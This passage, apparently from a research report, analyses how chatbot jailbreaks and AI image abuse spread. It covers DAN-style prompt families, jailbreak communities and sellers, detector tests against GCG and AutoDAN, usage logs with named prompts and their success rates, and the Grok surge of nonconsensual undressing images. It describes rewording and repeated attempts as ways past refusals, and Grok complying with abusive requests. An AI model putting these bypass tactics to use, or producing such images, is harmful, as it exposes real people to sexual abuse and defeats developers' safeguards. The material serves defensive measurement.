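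Prompts from the smaller families did slightly better, and three of them still worked more than 80% of the time. The better-known prompts may have done worse because they are the easiest for developers to block.

Light rewording restored much of the best prompts' lost effectiveness, but less of the average prompt's. Across all the prompts from large families, the most successful kind of rewording raised the average success rate from 10% to 39%, still well short of 69%. Getting past the safeguard typically took fewer than ten attempts, and four or fewer with the best prompts. Needing several attempts is a much larger obstacle for a curious person who tries twice than for a persistent attacker.

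Shen and colleagues mention patching as a possible reason the original DAN family ended, but the family's last recorded prompt is from 11 October, before the November update. OpenAI may have changed the public chatbot in ways that the tested versions don't reflect, or people may have moved on to newer families.

All of these success rates are out of date, because they describe models that OpenAI replaced long ago, and attacks assembled from public techniques now fail against some leading models. The findings on who shares jailbreaks, and where, are more likely to still hold, although the places have changed.

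### What became of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

When Shen and colleagues collected their data, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members. By December 2025 it had over 229,000, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, and Reddit banned it that month.

The reason for the ban is not entirely clear. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* reports that a user in the community posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and that another user responded with an AI-generated fake. Reddit removed both after WIRED asked about them. According to The Star (2025), a spokesperson cited the site's rule against intimate images made or shared without consent. But Reddit banned the community under a different rule, which forbids users to "break the site". PiunikaWeb mentions speculation, without offering evidence, that Reddit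 was protecting its data deals with AI companies.

PiunikaWeb also reports that Discord servers were filling up with former members and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It gives no numbers, but there is a precedent for such moves. In February 2018, Reddit banned r/deepfakes, which had over 90,000 subscribers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recounts that many of its members moved to a dedicated website, MrDeepFakes, where people published fake sexual images and learned to make them. Its operators had no reason to moderate the community.

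Groups devoted to jailbreaking survive. To Vima describes one, run by David McCarthy from San José, California, in which nearly 9,000 members exchange and discuss techniques. McCarthy spends most of his time trying to break models from Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI, and calls it an obsession that he loves. The group is far smaller than the banned subreddit, but the subreddit's count of 229,000 members includes people who joined and never came back, so the two numbers are hard to compare.

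Jailbreakers now seem to use different platforms for different purposes. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* summarises work by Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a company that monitors online threats. According to the article, people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and promote them on X, though Aliapoulios calls the part about X a subjective interpretation. X's terms of service have forbidden jailbreaking since January 2026.

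New model releases prompt new discussion of jailbreaks. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* records a Russian-language user announcing the release on a dark-web forum the next day, amid wider discussion of alleged jailbreaks. There is reason to doubt such claims, since Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, remarks that much of what circulated in earlier years was unverified and often didn't work. ZeroFox and Bitsight both sell threat intelligence, so they have a commercial interest in finding threats.

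### Forums where people learn image abuse

The largest recent archives come from forums where users make sexual images of real people without their consent. This is copycat misuse that mostly involves no jailbreak, because users can download open models that have no safeguards.

In *It Takes a Forum* (2026), Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues analysed 282,154 comments from a long-running series of 4chan threads and 78,308 posts and comments from six subreddits, dating from June to November 2025. After reading samples by hand, they trained a classifier to label what each 4chan comment did, such as asking for an image, supplying one or teaching others. Users of 4chan traded technical resources, while much of the activity on Reddit promoted commercial "nudify" apps. The researchers found links to 54 of these apps.

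Their most useful result is that "educators", who write guides, answer questions and help when something goes wrong, were linked to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer became a producer. The teaching may not have caused the change, since people who have already decided to make such images would naturally seek out a teacher. Individuals are also hard to follow on 4chan, where only 391 posters used names and they wrote about 4% of the comments. Still, the result suggests a difference from DAN, which anyone could paste without help. When an act takes some skill, the number of willing teachers may limit how fast it spreads, however many people read about it in the news.

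Publicity seems to draw people to such communities. Medeiros and colleagues cite an earlier report of sharp rises in forum activity after the press covered DeepNude, a 2019 app that generated fake nude images of women. The app was new, so both the app and the coverage could have contributed.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a different 4chan board, where some users post requests and others fulfil them. Over 41 days from late January 2026, they found 24,105 sexual images and videos that they judged to be AI-made. The most prolific producer accounted for 780, or about 3%. The paper describes a small core of producers who stimulate requests and train new producers, somewhat like the persistent accounts in the 2023 jailbreak data.

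About 56% of the items depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a shift from public figures towards people the users know. That is plausible because the tools have become easier to use. But the earlier research drew heavily on MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrity targets, so some of the change comes from the two websites' different rules. Ding and colleagues note that Telegram groups have more recently played the same role for people using xAI's chatbot Grok, which produced a surge of such images that became an international scandal.

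### Jailbreaks for sale

Someone who can sell a jailbreak has less reason to share it where it would be archived. People were already selling jailbreaks in the DAN era. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-criminals “Jailbreak” AI Chatbots For Malicious Ends* reports research by the security company SlashNext on chatbots that criminals advertised as custom-built. Apart from one called WormGPT, most only passed their customers' requests to a jailbroken public chatbot.

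In March 2026, a user named Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language crime forum about making Anthropic's Claude Opus write malware. By 21 June, Trim had moved from sharing to selling and was marketing a finished product that scans websites for weaknesses, according to Maor (2026) in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* adds that the product had the Claude jailbreaks built in. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for business partners, according to Antipov (2026) in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* on the Russian site SecurityLab.

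How well it works is unclear. Trim claimed that one way of dealing with refusals succeeded 90% of the time, but that is a seller's figure. Maor, who works for the security company Cato Networks, is not a neutral source either. A surge would depend on the number of paying customers, which is unknown.

Customers of these services never see the jailbreak, so they can't repost it, and no new prompt family forms. In the developer's logs, dozens of customers may look like one very busy account, so a surge would appear as more attempts per person, while the share of people trying would seem flat. A patch would cut off all the customers at once, but it would also give the seller a commercial reason to find a replacement quickly.

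### Sharing is not use

An archive of a jailbreak community shows who posted prompts but not who used them. In 2023, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, and Shen and colleagues found that 183 accounts, or 1.4%, had posted jailbreaks there. On r/ChatGPT, which had 2.3 million members, the proportion was below one in ten thousand. The archive would look the same whether the other members tried every prompt daily or never tried one, so a jailbreak's use could grow a thousandfold without any new posts.

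Closed groups pose a different problem because outsiders can't see the sharing at all. Researchers could read the "Anarchy" prompts only because they had found and joined the right Discord servers, which were among the larger and easier ones to find. Stevens also found jailbreak activity in direct messages and private marketplaces. Even open forums can become difficult to collect from. Medeiros and colleagues stopped collecting in November 2025 when the 4chan users moved to another board, whose archive was much harder to copy.

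Conversations with the models come closer to measuring use than archives of shared prompts do. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed conversations from general-purpose chatbots as well as dedicated jailbreaking communities. Developers can also see what people do with their models even if they have never posted a prompt anywhere. Anthropic, for example, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

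## Vote records and chat logs

Visitors to JailbreakChat could vote on the prompts listed there. A vote suggests that somebody tried the prompt, or at least had an opinion about it, so the site's records are better evidence of use than an archive of posts, but weaker evidence than a log of use. *JailbreaksOverTime*, by Julien Piet and colleagues, uses the votes to reconstruct which jailbreaks were popular on each day from late February to late December 2023.

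### Rebuilding popularity from old votes

The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, held 188 snapshots of the site from this period, which showed the upvotes and downvotes for each prompt. Piet and colleagues kept the 76 prompts that fitted in a single message and had a slot for any request. They calculated each prompt's net votes by subtracting downvotes from upvotes, and filled the gaps between snapshots by assuming the count changed at a steady rate.

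The reconstructed record blurs sudden bursts because it spreads votes evenly across the gaps between snapshots. At least 117 of the period's 305 days have no snapshot. If a prompt gained 200 votes in one evening during a ten-day gap, the record would show 20 votes a day for ten days.

The researchers say that a prompt goes viral on its "peak day", the day it received the most net votes. They treat this as the day the prompt appeared and discard all earlier votes, which removes the build-up that a forecaster would most like to see. Their reconstruction therefore sets the share of eventual users who have already tried the prompt by the peak to zero. In the Bass model, that share is (q − p)/2q, which is almost 50% for the earlier example of a surge led by sharing, with p at 0.002 and q at 0.5.

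Votes are also an imperfect sign of use. Only logged-in users could vote, and the site listed prompts by net votes, so the leading prompts were the easiest to find and upvote. An upvote from March still counted in October, even if the prompt had stopped working, unless the voter changed it. If the site took no new prompts after May, as Shen and colleagues' account suggests, later votes show only changes in the ranking of old prompts.

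### Novice and experienced users

To turn votes into something like use, Piet and colleagues imagine two types of user. Novices want any jailbreak that works and tend to find the famous ones. Experienced users follow the forums and try whatever is gaining attention. If v_i is the number of net votes for prompt i, each type gives the prompt a weight w_i:

novice: w_i = v_i, or 0 if v_i is negative

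experienced: w_i = dv_i/dt, or 0 if the votes are falling

Here dv_i/dt is the rate at which the prompt is gaining votes. With m prompts on the site, the chance that a user picks prompt i is its share of the total weight:

w_i / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_m)

In this example, which uses invented figures, the site lists three prompts. A is an old favourite that has started to lose votes, B is gaining votes slowly, and C is new and gaining them fast.

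| Prompt | Net votes | Change per day | Chance a novice picks it | Chance an experienced user picks it | Half-and-half mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | −5 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| B | 300 | +10 | 30% | 25% | 27.5% |
| C | 100 | +30 | 10% | 75% | 42.5% |

In the mixed population, C is the most used prompt although it has the fewest votes. But if novices made up more than 60% of users, A would be used most. Piet and colleagues assume the mix is even and do not estimate it from data.

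The usage in their dataset is therefore simulated. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random, with an even chance each time of following the novice or the experienced rule, which gave about 3,000 over the whole period. Because they drew the same number each day regardless of the news, the data cannot show a surge in attempts. The data can show only which prompts people might have chosen, and that depends on the assumed even split between the two rules.

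### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Piet and colleagues used the simulated jailbreaks to test a detector, a small language model they trained to tell requests containing jailbreaks from ordinary ones. They combined the simulated jailbreaks with 900 from Shen and colleagues' collection, after excluding role-plays that worked for only one purpose, and paired nearly all of them with harmful requests. They added 19,650 ordinary requests from a public chat log.

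A detector can miss jailbreaks or raise false alarms, and a developer can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. False alarms matter a great deal because most requests are harmless. If 3,000 of a million requests are jailbreaks, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 10,000 false alarms. One that wrongly flags 0.1% raises about 1,000.

At the stricter setting of 0.1%, the detector trained only on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% in the last month, nine months later. Over the whole test period, it missed about 4%. A second version, which the researchers retrained every week on its own labels, missed about 0.3%, the same as a version retrained on the correct labels.

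A jailbreak detector can improve by training on its own labels. Each week, the current detector labels the new requests, and the next version trains on those labels as if they were correct. If this week's jailbreaks are last month's with a new character name and a few extra sentences, the current detector still recognises them. The next version learns the new wording, which helps it recognise the following week's jailbreaks. The method works as long as the jailbreaks change only slightly between updates.

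The detector labels a new technique harmless if it looks nothing like the old ones, and the next version repeats the mistake because it is trained on those labels. Publicity could make this worse, since a viral prompt would add thousands of wrong labels in a single week. Piet and colleagues did not simulate such a surge, but they tested the detector on two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, that were absent from its training data. Of the attacks that drew a harmful answer, it caught only 14% for GCG and 10% for AutoDAN.

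Self-training also worked poorly when the first detector was weak. When that detector had only a week of correctly labelled data, self-training with a 1% false alarm rate missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.0% missed without retraining. The difference comes from a single run and could be chance, but retraining less often made the result even worse, as the explanation predicts.

The main result may overstate how well the detector would work in real use. The simulation drew each prompt about 40 times on average, so the detector repeatedly received the same text with a different request attached. The researchers also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector, but people often reword a jailbreak once it stops working. However, discarding the votes from before each peak day made prompts arrive abruptly, which should have made the test harder. The detector handled these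 sudden arrivals because the wording was familiar. A surge of people pasting a well-known prompt may therefore be fairly easy to block, unlike one that uses a new technique.

To detect new techniques, the team built a second system that checks a prompt's effect. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, it reports a universal jailbreak. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks. It can only act after a harmful answer, but in a surge the first few successful attacks would be enough to alert the developer.

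### Jailbreaks in logs of real conversations

The ordinary requests in that test came from WildChat, which is a better record of use than any vote count. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models through a public web page, with no account needed, to people who agreed to the release of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses.

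Many of the jailbreaks that people used there were exact copies of prompts circulating online. This is direct evidence that sharing leads to use, which archives of posts cannot give. Zhao and colleagues counted the seven most prominent:

| Prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now (DAN) | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
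| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

DAN, by far the most famous of these jailbreaks, had the most users and the lowest success rate. It accounts for 24% of the uses in the table but only about 7% of the successes. Narotica had less than half as many users but more than six times as many successes. DAN's fame seems to have led many people to try it a few times, and probably also drew the attention of OpenAI, which had good reason to block it first.

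Some of the difference comes from how Zhao and colleagues measured success. They counted an answer as a success if either of two toxicity classifiers flagged it, and according to one of them, 89% of toxic user messages were sexual. This measure favours prompts written to produce erotica. If a DAN user got malware or a politely worded forbidden political opinion, the classifiers might well have missed it.

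The other large public log is *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a million conversations with 25 models from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. It includes successful jailbreaks even of GPT-4 and Claude, which had more safety training than most of the others. The paper also presents a test set of 50 jailbreak conversations, made up of the top five attempts on each of ten models. That set was meant for comparing models and doesn't show how common jailbreaks were.

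### What share of people attempt them

Estimates of how common jailbreaks are differ by a factor of almost 40, mostly because researchers count different things.

| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues found in their WildChat sample | 0.27% of requests |
| WildChat addresses that used any of the seven prompts above | at most 0.63% of addresses |
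| Uses of those seven prompts | at most 0.95% of conversations |
| Conversations in which Creo and colleagues rated the user's text as toxic | 5.0% of conversations |
| WildChat user messages that either toxicity classifier flagged | 10.5% of messages |

The first three figures are closest to the meaning of "jailbreak" used here, but they undercount jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues found 54 by running about 19,700 requests through a small open model and reading the 1,200 that drew a toxic answer, so they missed any jailbreak that the model refused. The figures for the seven prompts exclude all other prompts and any requests that people worded themselves. For those seven prompts, the figures are upper limits, since one person may have used several of them and one conversation may contain several uses.

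Creo and colleagues drew the 5% figure from 2.2 million conversations in six datasets, two of which come from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. They count any conversation with a toxic user message as a jailbreak, successful if the answer was also toxic (36,288 conversations) and unsuccessful if not (73,941). They ignored intent because it is hard to measure, so their rule counts swearing at a chatbot as an attempted jailbreak but misses a polite request for bomb-making instructions. The toxicity ratings are also not very reliable. Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers on user messages, and both flagged only about 36% of the messages that at least one had flagged.

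My best guess is that around 1% of conversations on services like WildChat contained a recognisable jailbreak prompt. This estimate would be badly wrong if most people wrote their own jailbreaks. Grosse and Ebert's survey suggests that many do, since 28% of respondents had tried to get past a refusal. Researchers can't find a reworded question by searching for copied text.

It is also unclear how well these logs represent ordinary chatbots. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) argues that jailbreak attempts are usually more common on anonymous public platforms than on commercial ones such as ChatGPT. People came to the LMSYS site partly to test models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that such evaluation sessions bring out adversarial and explicit prompts. The two logs also differ from each other, with the same classifier flagging 6% of user messages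 in WildChat and 3% in a small sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Either figure could easily be several times too high or too low for another developer's service.

### A few heavy users

A share of conversations can reflect the habits of a few regular users more than those of the public. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that 2% of the WildChat users who wrote fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Fiction made up 34% of the sample, but only 7.1% when the researchers counted one conversation per user.

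Jailbreak use is concentrated too, with an average of 18.5 uses per Narotica user. A few of these users may account for hundreds of uses each, and many for only one. Zhao and colleagues' table does not break down uses by person, but anyone with access to the log could do so.

Refusals are one reason for repeated attempts. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used logs to study what users do after a model refuses them, comparing near-identical requests that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For about half of the models he could measure precisely, however, a refusal cut the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points.

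In one group of risky conversations with GPT-3.5, however, he found no clear drop. After a refusal, 78% of the follow-up messages that contained text repeated the request or pushed it further. Of all follow-up messages, 41% were empty, which makes the model try again. One user pasted in the same DAN prompt twice within a month. The model refused it once and answered it once, and the user continued only after the answer.

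Kireyev's result is relevant to the rate at which people give up (c in the epidemic model), but it doesn't give a value for c. Kireyev measured whether people left a conversation, and someone who closes one chat can open another and paste the prompt again.

### Whether the logs allow a before-and-after test

Testing for a publicity-driven surge requires knowing when each conversation took place and which ones came from the same person. The public version of LMSYS-Chat-1M is unsuitable because it has neither dates nor user identifiers. WildChat has both, in the form of a timestamp and a hashed IP address for each conversation.

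A researcher could search WildChat for the text of a jailbreak that the press covered after April 2023. They could then count its first-time users each day and compare them with first-time users of another prompt family that received no coverage. None of the log studies described here does this, though other studies may.

The test would have limited power. Over the 388 days of the original WildChat, DAN gained an average of about ten new users a week, with chance variation of about three either way. If publicity doubled that number for one week, the increase would probably stand out, but a rise of a fifth would be too small to detect. Counting uses instead of new users would be less reliable, because the seven prompts together had about 25 uses a day and a single busy user can nearly double that.

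Gaps in WildChat's coverage and changes to OpenAI's models also make surges harder to measure. WildChat started in April 2023, months after DAN had begun to spread, so it missed the best-known surge. Its GPT-4 page had no traffic from July to October 2023 because the budget ran out. OpenAI updated its models on 27 June 2023, and the share of toxic answers dropped sharply. Creo and colleagues found that the toxicity of users' own messages stayed roughly level, which suggests that the update lowered the success rate without discouraging people from trying.

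That flat trend does not rule out short surges. Suppose that jailbreaks make up 1% of messages and that classifiers flag 10% of messages in a normal month. If jailbreak attempts doubled for one week in four, the share flagged that month would rise only to about 10.25%, even if the classifiers flagged every extra attempt.

Internet addresses also don't reliably identify individuals, because several people can share one address and one person can use several. The fiction study grouped addresses with similar conversations and locations, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, along with 677,000 conversations. Its rule excluded any address with more than 161 conversations. This is reasonable for studying typical users, but it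 would also remove the most persistent jailbreakers.

The largest problem may be that somebody who reads about a ChatGPT jailbreak will normally try it on ChatGPT, not on a research project's web page like WildChat's. WildChat would record its existing users copying the prompt but would miss most of the new users the jailbreak attracted, so it could understate a surge on ChatGPT.

Kireyev's study comes closest to measuring a shift. Among risky conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, the refusal rate rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024, although the model's version and settings had not changed. After Kireyev accounted for the content of the requests, the date barely helped predict whether the model would refuse. The most likely explanation is that people had started sending different requests, the kind of distribution shift that testing before release would miss. Nothing connects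 the change to publicity, though, and 93% of these conversations came from addresses that appeared more than once, so a small number of regular users could have caused much of it.

### What developers publish from their own traffic

Developers could run the test properly because they hold records of the service that the press writes about, and their users have accounts. Piet and colleagues say that real traffic from a developer would be the most accurate test of a detector, but that privacy restrictions make it unavailable. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* mainly uses data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, where logins and cookies identify users far more reliably than internet addresses do. Those data cannot be released, so outsiders can repeat the analysis only on WildChat.

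Anthropic's abuse report on 832 banned accounts covers only people the company caught. To estimate what share of users misuse the service, we would also need the total number of accounts and a rough idea of how many offenders the company missed. A rise in bans from one report to the next could mean more misuse or better detection.

None of these figures shows how the adversarial share of a developer's users changes over time, and it is uncertain whether any developer publishes such data. Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations but a weaker reason to withhold totals, since weekly counts of active accounts and of accounts that tried a known jailbreak would reveal nothing about any individual. To make the weeks comparable, the developer would have to apply the same detector to all of them, including past weeks.

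## Incidents that drew imitators: counts and case reports

Most chatbots answer in private, so only their developers can count misuse. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also has a public account on the social network X, which xAI then owned. Anyone could tag the account under someone else's post and ask for an altered picture, and Grok posted the result as a reply. At the end of 2025, when large numbers of people began asking it to undress women in photographs, outsiders could count both the requests and the images.

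### How the Grok surge unfolded

Users had made the same kind of request before that December. According to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos*, an investigative report in May 2025 found that Grok was fulfilling such requests in public, and the chatbot then began to refuse. In August, xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content.

The Quint, an Indian news site, used X's search function to trace the start of the new wave. The earliest recent request it found that Grok had fulfilled came from a Canada-based account on 17 December. *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day, which found a growing number of successful requests between 20 and 22 December. On 24 December, Musk announced a tool that let users edit images on X without the permission of whoever had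 posted them. The Quint saw requests increase on 27 December, when one user posted them under many different people's pictures, and found hundreds by 30 December.

On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. The earlier requests show that the trend was already two weeks old, although two days later PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) credited him with starting it. It is still unclear how much he enlarged the trend.

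On 2 January, India's IT ministry ordered X to remove the images and French prosecutors promised to investigate. Musk responded to the trend with a laughing emoji that day, but the next day he threatened consequences for anyone who used Grok to make illegal content. X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ). On 14 January, it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

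### What each count measures

The most useful count comes from the New York Times, because it includes a baseline. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) uses data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

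Those totals cover every image, including harmless ones. To estimate how many were sexualised, the reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

Nobody seems to have published the same percentage for the nine days before, so it is unclear how much the sexualised images alone increased. Even if all 311,762 of the earlier images were sexualised, the rise to 1.8 million was almost sixfold. If only a tenth of them were, the rise was nearly sixtyfold.

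In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) found that 53% of a sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. The first two days of the boom fell in that week and probably produced most of its images, so the sample is weak evidence of what people were requesting before the boom.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) drew a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December onwards. According to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 (65%) were sexualised. CCDH applied this rate to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made over 11 days and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which scales up to about 23,000.

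In a random sample of this size, chance could shift the 65% by less than a percentage point, but the estimate for children by about a fifth in either direction. CCDH's definition matters much more, because it covered men as well as women and included any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not look at the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented.

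Over 24 hours from 5 to 6 January, deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found that Grok generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour on X, according to *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. The other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

On 2 January, Reuters watched X for ten minutes and counted 102 attempts to get people put into bikinis, according to ABP Live's *‘Make Bikini Thinner’*. The firm Peryton Intelligence reportedly counted 199,612 requests over that whole day.

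| Count by | What it covers | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues, with Tweet Binder | All images posted by Grok | 22–30 December | 311,762 |
| Conger and colleagues, with Tweet Binder | All images posted by Grok | 31 December–8 January | Over 4.4 million |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | 31 December–8 January | At least 1.8 million |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone | 11 days from 29 December | About 3 million |
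| Genevieve Oh | Suggestive or undressing images | 5–6 January | About 6,700 an hour |
| Peryton Intelligence | Requests | 2 January | 199,612 |
| Reuters | Attempts to get a bikini picture | Ten minutes on 2 January | 102 |

These figures are hard to combine. Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, so her count of 6,700 sexualised images an hour implies about 190,000 images of all kinds a day. The Times figures imply an average of about 490,000 a day. Either the surge had shrunk by more than half by 5 January or Oh's collection missed many images, so a graph joining the two sources would show a decline that may not have happened. The Reuters rate would give about 14,700 attempts a day, a fourteenth of Peryton's number, presumably because a reporter scrolling through X sees only some of the requests.

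Much less is known about how many people took part. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 users, or 2.4 images each. The real average must be at least that high, since the sample would have missed some of each person's images. If the average was no lower in the following week, fewer than 1.9 million people made the 4.4 million images. That is about 0.3% of X's 550 million users, a figure given in *Grok Supercharges the Nonconsensual Pornography Epidemic* (Williams, 2026). The true share could be far smaller, and the estimate includes people who asked for harmless pictures.

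### What could have caused the jump

The 14-fold difference between the two nine-day totals is not enough by itself to show that Musk caused the increase. If the number of images had grown by a steady 34% a day over those 18 days, the totals would have differed by the same factor without any boost on 31 December.

However, Conger and colleagues also had daily counts, and they write that interest "exploded" on the day of Musk's posts. Such a sudden jump suggests a sudden cause, and posts by the platform's owner are an obvious candidate. But it was also New Year's Eve, when many people were off work and there were more photos to alter, as people posted pictures of themselves dressed up for parties. ABP Live describes a musician in Rio de Janeiro, Julie Yukari, who posted a picture of herself in a red dress that day. Within hours, strangers were getting Grok to undress her in the picture.

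Data from dedicated undressing sites would help separate the two explanations, because those sites should also have become busier if the holiday caused much of the jump. Oh counted the images on several of them, but the published figure covers only one day in January, so we can't tell whether activity had risen since December.

The best evidence on safeguards comes from comparing May with December. In May, the press reported the same misuse of Grok, and the replies were just as public, but Grok started refusing. No large surge is on record from that time, though nobody seems to have counted. In December, Grok complied, and Chan (2026), in the Associated Press article *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, reports that the problem snowballed when Grok apparently began granting large numbers of requests to modify other people's pictures.

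It is less clear why Grok had become so compliant. The editing tool made requests easier, but some had succeeded before Musk announced it. BOOM's *Look What You Made Me Do (Cover by Grok xAI)* relays CNN's reporting that Musk had complained to xAI staff some weeks earlier about restrictions on the image generator, and that three members of xAI's small safety team left around the same time. BOOM adds that the restrictions were then lifted. Lifting them would explain the change since May, but the complaint and departures don't prove that anyone loosened the safeguards.

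Grok's public replies probably did most to spread the idea. Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other posts, and that nearly all of these came from someone other than the original author. Everyone who read the thread saw the result and the short request that produced it, which they could copy. With DAN, somebody had to take a screenshot and post it elsewhere before others could see the result. In the Bass model, this visibility would raise q, the coefficient for imitation.

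In CCDH's sample, 29% of the sexualised images of children were still accessible on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Some users had their own reasons to join in. The Quint notes that X pays subscribers whose posts attract attention, which gave them an incentive to post shocking pictures. Williams saw people make the request under news stories as a kind of joke. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* reports that by the second week, a sizeable part of the visible content came from adult performers who asked Grok to undress them in their own pictures to benefit from the attention.

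Most likely, Grok's compliance made the surge possible, its public replies spread it, and Musk's post and the holiday then added to growth that was already under way. The evidence is too weak to divide the 14-fold increase among these causes. If daily counts showed that most of the growth came before Musk posted, much less of the increase could be attributed to him.

### Whether press criticism fed the surge

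The requests continued for days despite criticism. Oh counted 6,700 an hour three or four days after the first governments had intervened and news organisations around the world had covered the story. Chan notes that users could still get such images on 6 January.

It is harder to tell whether the coverage brought in additional users. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and there was other major news that week. Indicator reports that fake pictures of the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, were filling social media feeds at the time. People who came to X for that news would have raised traffic even if none of them used Grok.

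Individual cases suggest that protesting against deepfakes could attract more abuse. An influencer who goes by BBJess told Bloomberg that the posts about her got worse after she defended herself on X and criticised the deepfakes. Her experience may be typical, but reporters would have been less likely to take an interest in people whose complaints were ignored or who saw the requests stop.

At least one person making the images worried about publicity. Indicator quotes a Telegram user who complained that too many public requests would "destroy grok fakes" and wanted to keep them in private groups. His prediction turned out to be largely correct. Some Discord users had kept jailbreaks off public sites in 2023 for the same reason.

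The restrictions had a much clearer effect than the criticism alone. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), verified users accounted for 22% of images before X limited image generation and nearly all of them afterwards. If those users kept generating images at the same rate, the total fell by 78%. The share of images showing people in minimal attire also dropped, from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Together, these figures imply that the number of such images on X fell by more than 95%. This would overstate the fall if people subscribed in order to keep making them.

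Misuse also fell by less than the drop on X suggests, because the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes of politicians. In June 2026, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) relayed a report that sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. That share includes fiction and pictures of invented people, so it doesn't measure abuse, but it suggests that demand outlasted the public trend.

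Criticism therefore seems to have reduced requests on X mainly by pressing the company to act, and may have increased them until it did. Attention to a crackdown may have had a similar effect on a 4chan board, where *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) documents a rise in requests after US lawmakers passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

### Mostly permitted use

Most people in the Grok surge did not use jailbreaks. AI Forensics stresses that they made simple requests and had no need to circumvent the system. Because the safeguards allowed many of these requests, the people who made them would not count as adversarial users, and the images they received would not count as "harmful outputs" in the four-factor equation, however much harm the images did.

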